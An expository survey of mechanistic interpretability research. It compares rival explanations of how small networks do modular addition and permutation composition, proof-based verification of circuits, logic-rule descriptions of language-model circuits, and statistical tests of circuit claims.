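In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and reported another. The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and they attributed this multiplication to attention. When they fixed the attention weights to a constant, the network still learned to add (now modulo 59), but by an apparently different method, which they called the pizza.

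The pizza algorithm starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07) and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is (0.93, 0.25). Both pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, another pair with the same sum, lies on that line on the other side of the centre. Each answer therefore has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc. The network can treat the two slices alike using only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

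The two methods predict different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos \frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the right answer, the clock gives 1 in both examples, while the pizza gives 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, so it contains no information about the answer. The network needs circles with other frequencies to compensate.

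Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements to separate the methods.

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in the embedding of $b$, using the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The pizza only uses the sum of the embeddings, so it should score 1.
- Distance irrelevance groups the input pairs by the difference $a-b$, takes the standard deviation of the correct logit within each group, and divides the average by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is low when the logit depends on the difference, as in the pizza.

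"The Clock and the Pizza" reports a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17 for its example with constant attention, and 0.33 and 0.85 for its example with ordinary attention. The first result fits the pizza well. The second fits the clock less well than it seems to, because a pure clock should score 0 on gradient symmetricity rather than 0.33. Differentiating the clock formula gives a cosine similarity of $\cos w_k(a-b)$, which averages zero over all pairs.

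Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Among transformers that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers met that standard. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

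### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. It compares this to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list.

Their common algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets. The exact theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 has none.

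A neuron can still pick out numbers that are nearly equivalent. One of the pizza network's circles had frequency 17. On that circle, adding 7 to a number moves it 17 × 7 = 119 steps of 1/59 of a turn, which is two full turns and one step. So 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours, and a neuron with this frequency responds to them similarly. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Each neuron gives a weak clue about which run contains the answer, and clues from several frequencies together narrow down the answer.

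They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If $m$ frequencies are random and

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer modulo $n$ leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$. For $n = 59$, five frequencies give a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks of both kinds, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. An exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which uses every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

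An algorithm this abstract might seem to fit anything, but it makes a testable claim about the neurons. Before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron should compute a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, both with the same frequency:

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R)$$

McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, and the networks still answered every test question correctly across a wide range of training settings. In transformers with several layers, fitting the neurons in later layers also required waves in $a+b$.

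Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons fit products of waves, whereas McCracken and colleagues described them as sums of waves. Both descriptions can be right, because McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' input before the ReLU and Nanda and colleagues fitted the output after it. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock does not occur naturally. They group neurons by frequency and examine the shape that each group's joint inputs form over all pairs $(a,b)$. They prove that the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine this shape. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group encodes only the sum of the two points on the circle, and the shape is a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the group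 encodes the two points separately, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the single circle that the clock requires.

They also downloaded the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both the "clock" and the "pizza" networks formed discs, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the networks with learned attention were 0.03 from those with constant attention, and both were at least 0.17 from MLP-Concat, a design that has no attention and receives the two embeddings side by side.

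MLP-Concat also exposes a flaw in the older measurements. It has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so it would count as a clock by those measurements, although it has no attention to do the multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measurements detect whether neurons have unequal phases.

But they overstate the similarity. The distance between the two attention designs in gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which they call small in the text but label a very strong difference in their table. They also found that some neurons in the networks with learned attention contain a wave in $a+b$, so attention does perform a little of the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues described.

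| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Learned attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | several circles | several circles |
| First-layer neurons before the ReLU | a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ | the same, with a wave in $a+b$ added in a few |
| Shape formed by neurons of one frequency | disc | disc |
| Gradient symmetricity in the original example | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance in the original example | 0.17 | 0.85 |
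| Errors when only one circle is left | depend on $a-b$ | do not depend on $a-b$ |

The last row gives a practical reason to keep the distinction. To predict the mistakes each network will make after the same damage, a researcher has to know which kind of network it is. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will learn.

Later researchers have treated the part the two accounts share as settled. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) starts from the finding that networks place numbers on circles and examines how training selects the frequencies.

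### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them in which every element has an inverse. Another is $S_5$, the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. A network for this task receives two permutations $a$ and $b$ and must pick their product $ab$ from the 120 possibilities.

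*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. The algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements.

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal.

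The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, which means $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case. For $S_5$, the networks most often used the "sign" representation and a four-dimensional one called "standard". The trace in the standard representation is the number of items the permutation leaves in place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer wrong by a single swap scores 2.

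In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces of these two representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. They could recover the matrix $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons almost perfectly, and removing the matrix for the standard representation destroyed performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. Nearly every neuron gave almost constant values within each coset of some subgroup. For example, all the permutations that send item 1 to place 5 form a coset. In their account, the network finds the product by determining which cosets contain it, without multiplying any matrices larger than 1 × 1.

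A neuron can test whether the product sends item 1 to place 5 by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place from which the permutation applied second moves an item to place 5, and subtracts the value of the place to which the permutation applied first moves item 1. If these are the same place, say place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron doesn't fire. If they are places 1 and 2 respectively, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, so the neuron fires and counts against every answer that sends 1 to 5. The ReLU turns negative results into zero, so those cases need a second neuron with the signs reversed.

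Stander and colleagues tested predictions of this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for the second neuron, kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They note that the matrix account does not predict this last result.

Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts, though. Two permutations share one of these cosets for every item that they send to the same place. The number of cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ is therefore the number of items that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which is the trace plus one, so counting shared cosets ranks the answers in the same order as taking the trace. Recovering the matrix from the neurons doesn't show which account is right either. Twenty-five perfect switches, one for each case of "the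 product sends item $i$ to place $j$", would form a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, which is itself a matrix for the product. One could calculate the standard matrix from that table even if the network had never multiplied two matrices.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts describe real properties of individual neurons but leave out how the neurons work together. In the standard representation, five evenly spaced vectors stand for the five items, and every permutation only rearranges these vectors, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set. Projecting the vectors onto one direction gives five numbers, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, all using the same direction. The circuit's output then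 depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, not on which question the circuit received.

They prove that a neuron's values come from a ρ-set exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than a second four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, even though the matrices are the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

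Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove that a given network is accurate, a method they took from Gross and colleagues (2024). Running a network on all 14,400 pairs can always prove its accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
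2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to any other.
3. It calculates an upper bound on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, in the direction that would reduce this margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this bound. The real network must get those pairs right.

If the margin is 5 and the bound is 3, the right answer still leads by at least 2 in the real network. With a bound of 6, the program can't guarantee that the network is correct, even if it is. The explanation makes the second step faster because the idealised network treats all questions alike, so one run is enough to check it.

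Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$, all of which were 100% accurate.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | – |

Although the average for ρ-sets doesn't show it, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues could identify a cause for many of the failures, such as neurons that did not share a direction or pairs of vectors with no neuron. In the 55 networks without either defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The test therefore revealed gaps in their own explanation, even though all 100 networks had the properties described in both earlier papers.

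The coset account's score of 0% is weaker evidence against it, because the account leaves many of the weights unspecified and the program has to use worst-case assumptions for them. Wu and colleagues say some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They did not report a separate score for the matrix account, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained, but they say they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

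They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have counted against the coset account, Stander and colleagues' results were not strong evidence for it. This complicates McCracken and colleagues' attempt to extend their theory to all groups, because they treat the coset account as having refuted the matrix one.

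*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for judging whether an interpretation is valid. Its case study is a two-layer transformer for 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of two-part conditions. For example, "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)" is satisfiable because making $x_1$ true meets both conditions. The data are two million formulas, half of them satisfiable, each with ten conditions and up to five variables.

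Such a network is a hard case for any validity test. It could try all 32 assignments, or it could treat each condition as an implication ("if $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ must be true") and look for a contradiction. Both methods give the correct answer on every formula, and that answer is only yes or no, so the output is much weaker evidence of which method the network uses than 120 logits are.

### What language models lack

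Researchers could make progress on the disputes about arithmetic partly because they studied the same networks, or rebuilt them from the same instructions. Language-model researchers have this advantage too, since anyone can download GPT-2 small.

Researchers can even test every input if the task is narrow enough. For $S_5$, the whole task is 14,400 pairs. The IOI study's 15 templates and 100 names give only about ten times as many inputs, with 148,500 combinations of template and ordered name pair before any change of place or object. But those templates are a sample that the researchers wrote, so a guarantee for them would not cover names in ordinary text, where nobody can list the inputs or always say which continuation is correct.

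The explanations are also far less complete. Wu and colleagues could replace a whole network with formulas and bound the difference. The IOI circuit assigns roles to heads but includes no formula for what each head writes, and it leaves out the MLP blocks. A proof would need worst-case bounds for everything missing, as the proof for the coset account did, and would probably guarantee nothing. The circuit's 87% faithfulness is an average, so it can't provide the limit that a proof needs for each prompt.

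Even without a complete explanation, researchers can look for an experiment where two accounts predict different results, as Stander and colleagues did when they replaced the ReLU. They had unusually good conditions for this, including a small network, every possible input and a well-developed mathematical theory of the task. They still found the project difficult and the circuits surprising.

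## Writing circuits as logical rules that can be compared

The rival accounts of arithmetic networks were easy to compare because researchers had written them as mathematics. But circuits in language models usually come as diagrams with labels such as "name mover", and there is no standard way to calculate whether one diagram is a special case of another.

In May 2026, Aljaafari and colleagues proposed writing circuits as logical rules, which can be compared by calculation. They treat interpretation as building a theory, with individual circuits as the observations and general rules as the theory. A program learns the rules using inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that dates from 1991.

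### Learning a rule from examples

An ILP program starts with background facts, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for rules that explain the positive examples without implying any of the negative ones. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, illustrate this with a family. The program knows that Henry is Jane's father, that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, and that a grandfather is the father of a parent, but it doesn't know what a parent is. The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. The negative examples are that John is not Henry's grandfather and Alice is not John's. From these the program can guess a rule:

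```
parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)
```

Logicians call this kind of rule a clause. The conclusion comes before the arrow and the conditions come after it, as in "X is a parent of Y ← X is the mother of Y". The words "parent" and "mother" are predicates, which name the properties and relations that can appear in a rule.

Write $B$ for the background facts, $H$ for the learned rules, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the positive and negative examples. The rules have to satisfy

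$$B \not\models E^+, \qquad B \wedge H \models E^+, \qquad B \wedge H \wedge E^- \not\models \square$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies" and $\square$ is a contradiction. The background alone must not explain the positive examples, or there would be nothing to learn. Adding the rules must explain them, and the result must not contradict the negative examples. The rule about mothers meets all three conditions, although it leaves out fathers, because none of the examples required them.

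Scientists have used ILP for this kind of theory-building before. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a 1992 project on drug design. An ILP program received pairs of drugs in which the first was more active than the second, along with facts about their chemical structure. It learned rules that predict the more active drug from properties such as the flexibility of the groups attached at certain positions. A chemist could read and criticise these rules. ILP can also learn from very few examples, which suits a field with few well-studied circuits.

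### A worked example with made-up circuits

The three circuits below are invented. Circuits p and q are positive examples of copying, and r, which does something else, is a negative example. An "early" head is in the first half of its network, and a "late" head is in the second half.

| Circuit | Facts |
|---|---|
| p | early(p, a), late(p, b), edge(p, a, b) |
| q | early(q, c), late(q, d), mlp(q, m), edge(q, c, d), edge(q, c, m), edge(q, m, d) |
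| r | early(r, e), late(r, f), mlp(r, n), edge(r, e, n) |

One common search strategy starts with a rule that is too general and adds conditions to it. With no conditions at all, every circuit counts as a copying circuit, including r. Requiring an early head and a late head doesn't help, since r has both. Requiring an edge from one to the other excludes r and keeps p and q:

```
Rule 1:  copying(K) ← early(K, X), late(K, Y), edge(K, X, Y)
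```

Rule 1 covers p because replacing K with p, X with a and Y with b turns its conditions into early(p, a), late(p, b) and edge(p, a, b), which are all in the table. It also covers q, with q, c and d as the replacements. It doesn't cover r, because X would have to be e and Y would have to be f, and the table has no edge from e to f.

A stricter rule also requires a second route, through an MLP block:

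```
Rule 2:  copying(L) ← early(L, U), late(L, V), edge(L, U, V),
                      mlp(L, W), edge(L, U, W), edge(L, W, V)
```

Rule 2 covers q, with c, d and m for U, V and W. It doesn't cover p, which has no MLP block.

### Testing whether one rule is more general

Aljaafari and colleagues compare rules by θ-subsumption. The test treats a clause as a set that contains its conclusion and the negation of each condition. A substitution θ replaces variables with other variables or with names. Clause $C$ θ-subsumes clause $D$ if there is a substitution θ for which

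$$C\theta \subseteq D$$

Take Rule 1 as $C$ and Rule 2 as $D$, and let θ replace K with L, X with U and Y with V. Rule 1 becomes

```
copying(L) ← early(L, U), late(L, V), edge(L, U, V)
```

Rule 2 contains Rule 1's conclusion and all three of its conditions, so Rule 1 subsumes Rule 2. The reverse does not hold, because Rule 2 has a condition about an MLP block that no substitution can turn into anything in Rule 1. Rule 1 is therefore strictly more general.

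A related calculation finds what two circuits have in common. Muggleton and De Raedt describe the least general generalisation, which is the most specific clause that subsumes two given clauses. To compute it for p and q, one pairs each fact about p with every fact about q that uses the same predicate, and replaces each pair of different names with a variable. The single edge in p pairs with all three edges in q, so the result is

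```
copying(K) ← early(K, X), late(K, Y), edge(K, X, Y), edge(K, X, Z), edge(K, T, Y)
```

The last two conditions are redundant, because Z can stand for the same component as Y, and T for the same component as X. Dropping them leaves Rule 1, which is therefore the strongest description in this vocabulary that fits both circuits.

Two variables in a rule can stand for the same thing. Muggleton and De Raedt point out that adding the condition mother(X, Z) to the rule about parents gives an equivalent rule, since Z can be the same child as Y. Similarly, a rule with variables for two S-inhibition heads fits a circuit with only one, unless the rule also requires the heads to be different.

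In this example, every fact about p has a counterpart in q, so any rule made from these predicates that covers p will also cover q. Singling out p would require a condition such as "has no MLP block".

For the IOI findings, this method would be more useful than an overlap score because it would show which claims have support from both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m and which from only one. A rule that requires an S-inhibition head to feed a name mover fits both models. A stricter rule, which also requires a duplicate token head to feed the S-inhibition head, fits only GPT-2 small. But this comparison works only if both teams mean the same thing by "name mover".

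### Two descriptions of each circuit

Aljaafari and colleagues describe every circuit at two levels. The first, a Causal Functional Signature, characterises what the components do. It uses token-role profiles and causal attribution, which estimates how much each component affects the output. The profiles presumably record which kinds of token a component deals with, such as the repeated name or the last word of the prompt.

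The second is an architectural signature, written $\tau_{\text{arch}}$, which describes how the circuit is built. ILP learns it from structural predicates that do not depend on the size of the model, such as "in the last third of the network". "In layer 9" would be a poor predicate because layer 9 is near the end of a 12-layer model but well before the middle of a 24-layer one.

In their abstract, Aljaafari and colleagues report that the functional signatures showed some types of task relying on attention heads that copy, and others on MLP blocks that bind (link an item to its role or property). The learned rules separated circuits by structure "substantially better" than graph kernels and feature vectors (lists of numerical properties) did. They also supported transfer between model sizes and between model families.

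Better separation means the rules preserve structural differences that the other two methods lose. Those differences could still come from something other than the computation, such as the circuit search. Graph kernels may also be a weak baseline, since they added little to raw patching effects in Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's tests. Attribution scores without any rules would be a stronger one.

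### Circuits for semantic roles

The same researchers had already mapped a set of circuits that such descriptions would need to cover. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) studied how models represent the role a word plays in an event. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a goal, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with an instrument, such as "truck". The prompts differ only in the preposition, so comparing them isolates the role.

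They used EAP-IG to extract circuits for eight roles in LLaMA-1B and three sizes of Pythia. They kept the 200 highest-scoring edges and used only prompt pairs that the model completed correctly. For two of the roles, location and instrument, they also tested the Pythia-1B circuits on reworded prompts, for example with "near the" in place of "in the". Faithfulness was 0.73 for location, 0.05 lower than with the original wording, and 0.66 for instrument, 0.02 higher. This is some evidence that the circuits respond to the role and not just to one phrase.

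They call the circuits highly localised because, in Pythia-1B, the top 20 components carried about 90% of the attribution for each of the four main roles. But the appendix defines this as a share of the attribution within the circuit, and the final circuits had only 31 to 36 components. If all components in a 34-component circuit had equal attribution, any 20 of them would carry 59%.

The paper lists the heads in a trimmed version of each Pythia-1B circuit. Dividing the model's 16 layers into rough thirds gives the following pattern.

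| Role | Early heads (layers 0–5) | Middle heads (6–10) | Late heads (11–15) | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.6 | – | 12.2 | 16 |
| Goal | – | 6.0 | 12.2, 14.5 | 15 |
| Topic | 0.2 | 6.0 | 12.2, 14.5 | 15 |
| Source | 3.7 | 6.0 | 12.2, 14.5, 15.5 | 14 |
| Instrument | 3.7 | 6.0 | 12.2, 14.5 | 16 |
| Location | 1.0 | – | 12.2, 13.4, 14.5 | 16 |
| Beneficiary | 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.2, 14.5, 15.0, 15.5 | 16 |
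| Time | 3.5, 3.7 | 6.0, 9.2, 10.1 | 12.2, 14.5, layer 15 | 15 |

Which circuits a rule covers depends on the choice of predicates. A rule that requires an early head and a late head covers seven of the eight circuits and excludes the one for goals. But if "early" means the first half of the network, head 6.0 counts as early and the rule covers all eight.

The Topic and Instrument circuits both have one early, one middle and two late heads, so no rule about the positions of heads can distinguish them. But one of the strongest edges in the Topic circuit feeds the values of head 14.5, which determine what the head copies, and the Instrument circuit has no edge of this kind. A vocabulary for describing circuits therefore needs to separate edges that change what a head copies from edges that change where it attends.

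The other components are MLP blocks and possibly the model's input and output. Every circuit in the table contains at least 12 of Pythia-1B's 16 MLP blocks. These circuits look like examples of the MLP-based binding that the later signatures picked out. But Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks dominate EAP-IG circuits in some models regardless of the task, so the search method may partly explain why these circuits contain so many.

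### From Pythia to LLaMA

Aljaafari and colleagues tested how far the semantic-role circuits carry over to other models by comparing the models' 30 most important components and 30 most important edges.

| Models | Component overlap | Edge overlap | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
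| Pythia-1B and LLaMA-1B | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

They conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. Surprisingly, the largest component overlap is between models from different families.

The labels may explain much of that overlap. The paper identifies components by layer and head number and describes no other way of matching them across models. Pythia-1B and LLaMA-1B both have 16 layers, so their MLP blocks have the same 16 names. If both lists of 30 contain all these blocks, plus the input and the output, those 18 labels would give an overlap of 18/42, or 0.43, even if no heads matched. An overlap of 0.51 corresponds to about 20 shared labels.

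The comparisons with Pythia-14M have a different problem. That model has six layers, each with four heads and one MLP block, which makes 30 components. A list of its 30 most important components is nearly a list of the whole model.

Spectral distance compares the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from each circuit's 50 strongest edges. Renaming the components doesn't change these eigenvalues, so the comparison doesn't depend on the labels. The distance of 0.02 between Pythia-1B and LLaMA-1B is small compared with 0.12, but a comparison with the distance between circuits for two unrelated tasks would be more informative. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret small distances as functional similarity, although the eigenvalues depend only on the pattern and strength of the connections.

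The partial transfer from Pythia to LLaMA is therefore a resemblance in structure, and the component overlap probably overstates it. Predicates that do not depend on model size would be better because they could match late heads in different models even when their index numbers differ.

### What the predicates leave out

*ADVENT* (2026) notes that an ILP system without suitable predicates cannot find rules that explain its target well. For example, if the system has no predicate for the token position at which a head acts, its learned rules will not include position, however much it matters.

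ILP researchers have worked on programs that invent new predicates, but predicates become harder to interpret as they build on earlier inventions, which is a serious drawback if the aim is a theory people can read. *ADVENT* uses a language model to propose predicates, then runs them on examples to test whether they generalise. In preliminary experiments, some proposals broke the rules of the logic language and others captured overly specific patterns.

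### Learning the search method instead of the mechanism

According to Cropper and Dumančić, ILP usually treats anything not listed as a fact as false. This is risky for circuits, because an edge may be missing only because its score fell just below the threshold. A condition such as "has no MLP block" could then reflect the choice of threshold rather than the network.

A rule can also accurately separate two groups of circuits that use the same mechanism. This could happen with the circuits for rare and common words in which Makou and colleagues found phantom specialization.

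One could measure this problem by testing the program on groups of circuits that it should not be able to separate, such as circuits from repeated searches on the same task. If it separates these groups as well as it separates circuits for different tasks, the separation is not evidence about mechanisms. The functional signature does not solve the problem if its attribution scores come from the same search that selected the edges.

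### Similar structure and different computation

Structural rules cannot distinguish circuits that have identical wiring but compute different things. A rule that subsumes another is more general in that it covers at least as many structures, but the circuits it covers may still use different algorithms.

The semantic-role study contains a related warning. During training, the structure of Pythia-1B's circuits changed smoothly while their faithfulness jumped around. The faithfulness of the Beneficiary circuit rose sharply at step 50,000, fell sharply and then partly recovered. The same architectural signature could therefore fit a circuit when it reproduces the behaviour well and when it does not. (The paper also claims that the structure settles before the model comes to depend on the circuit. Its own timings don't support this. In all seven roles with both dates, ablating the circuit began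 to hurt at or before the step at which the structure settled.)

The functional signature comes closer to answering this objection than the others. A signature that records the direction of a head's effect and which name it acts on would distinguish GPT-2 small's negative name movers from Pythia's copy suppression heads, even if they occupy the same position in their circuits.

Writing a circuit as a logical rule still does not establish what a component computes. An attribution score gives the size of a component's effect and a token profile shows where it is active, but several operations could produce the same score and profile. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation a component is supposed to perform and derive predictions from it, including which downstream quantities should change and which should stay the same.

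Other researchers have used logic to state the computation itself. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, studied small transformers that add 1 to a binary number. They started from a program in B-RASP, a formal language for computations that transformers can carry out. For input bits $b_1 \dots b_n$, the program gives output bit $k$ as

$$y_k = b_k \oplus (b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n)$$

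Here $\oplus$ is 1 when its two inputs differ, and $\wedge$ means "and". The part in brackets is the carry, which is 1 if every bit to the right is 1. The carry is always 1 for the last bit because it has no bits to its right. For 1011, the carry is 1 for the last three bits and 0 for the first, so the last three bits flip and the answer is 1100.

Lu and colleagues turned the program into a causal model with three variables: the bit retrieved from the input, the carry and the output. They then used distributed alignment search to look for each variable in a trained two-layer network and swapped its value between inputs. The network's output matched the program's prediction for 98% of swaps of the retrieved bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output. Incorrect programs did no better than chance. The carry result is the most informative, because swapping the output variable is close to swapping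 the answer itself. The search could only rotate the activations, so it lacked the flexibility that let Sutter and colleagues fit an algorithm to random networks.

If two networks passed this test for the same program, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than matching architectural signatures. But Lu and colleagues started with an exact program. ILP can at least begin with circuits that nobody has written a program for, and its rules might suggest which programs to test.

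### Whose predicates

θ-subsumption compares predicates by name. If one team writes "early" and another writes "first_half", their rules will not match, even if both mean the same heads. If both write "early" but one means the first third of the network, the rules will match when they should not. The drug-design program had an easier start, because it used properties that chemists already knew how to measure. Circuit researchers have no agreed measurement for most of the roles they name.

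If researchers agreed on predicates, they could build on each other's rules. Cropper and Dumančić explain that learned rules are written in the same language as the background facts, so a program can store one rule and use it to learn the next. A rule about copying circuits could then serve as background for learning about IOI. An artefact in the first rule would pass into the second, so it is important to test each rule on other teams' circuits before storing it.

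So far, the signatures come from one research group. A second group could test the vocabulary by extracting circuits with another search method and writing them down using only the published definitions. If the original rules still covered the right circuits, that would show that the vocabulary works for people who did not invent it.

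## Deciding how much evidence a claim about a mechanism has

Subsumption can show that one circuit claim is more general than another, but both may still be false. To judge whether a claim is true, researchers need to know how strongly their experiments support it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal statistical tests for the hypothesis that small subnetworks carry out a model's abilities, and applied them to six published circuits.

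### Three tests for six circuits

Shi and colleagues started from three criteria. A circuit should perform as well as the full model, the model should be unable to do the task without it, and it should contain no unnecessary edges. Each criterion has a strict test:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have about a 50% chance of outscoring the other. Shi and colleagues allowed a deviation of 10 percentage points.
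- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. To obtain irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
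|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that Tracr compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Comparing years, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits did better on an easier test, in which both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But both also had many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half the edges in the year-comparison circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

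Passing one of the strict tests is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass only means that the test did not detect a violation. With five prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation. The equivalence test also ignores how large the differences between the circuit and the model are. Suppose the model's logit difference is always 3.5, and the circuit's is 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. This circuit passes even though it is off by 3.5 on every prompt, while a circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails.

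### Stopping when the score looks good

Most circuit papers report a score instead of a test. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for that score assumes that the researchers chose the number of prompts in advance. If they keep checking the result and stop when they like it, the interval will miss the true score more than 5% of the time. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a trial with 20 looks at the data. Methods that ignored the repeated looks gave false positives 13–15% of the time, when the target was 2.5%.

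In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) constructs intervals for circuit scores that let researchers stop an experiment whenever they want. With 95% probability, the true score lies inside the interval at every stage of the experiment. Asiaee applied the method to five versions of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with 3 to 13 heads. The score was the share of the logit difference recovered by replacing the heads' corrupt activations with clean ones, capped at 100%. For every version, fewer than 120 prompts were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%.

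The precise scores hardly help decide which heads belong in the circuit, because three heads recovered 96.4% and thirteen recovered only 97.2%. Asiaee states that the method certifies the estimate of a score, not whether the score captures the mechanism.

### The nearest mechanism that would make the claim false

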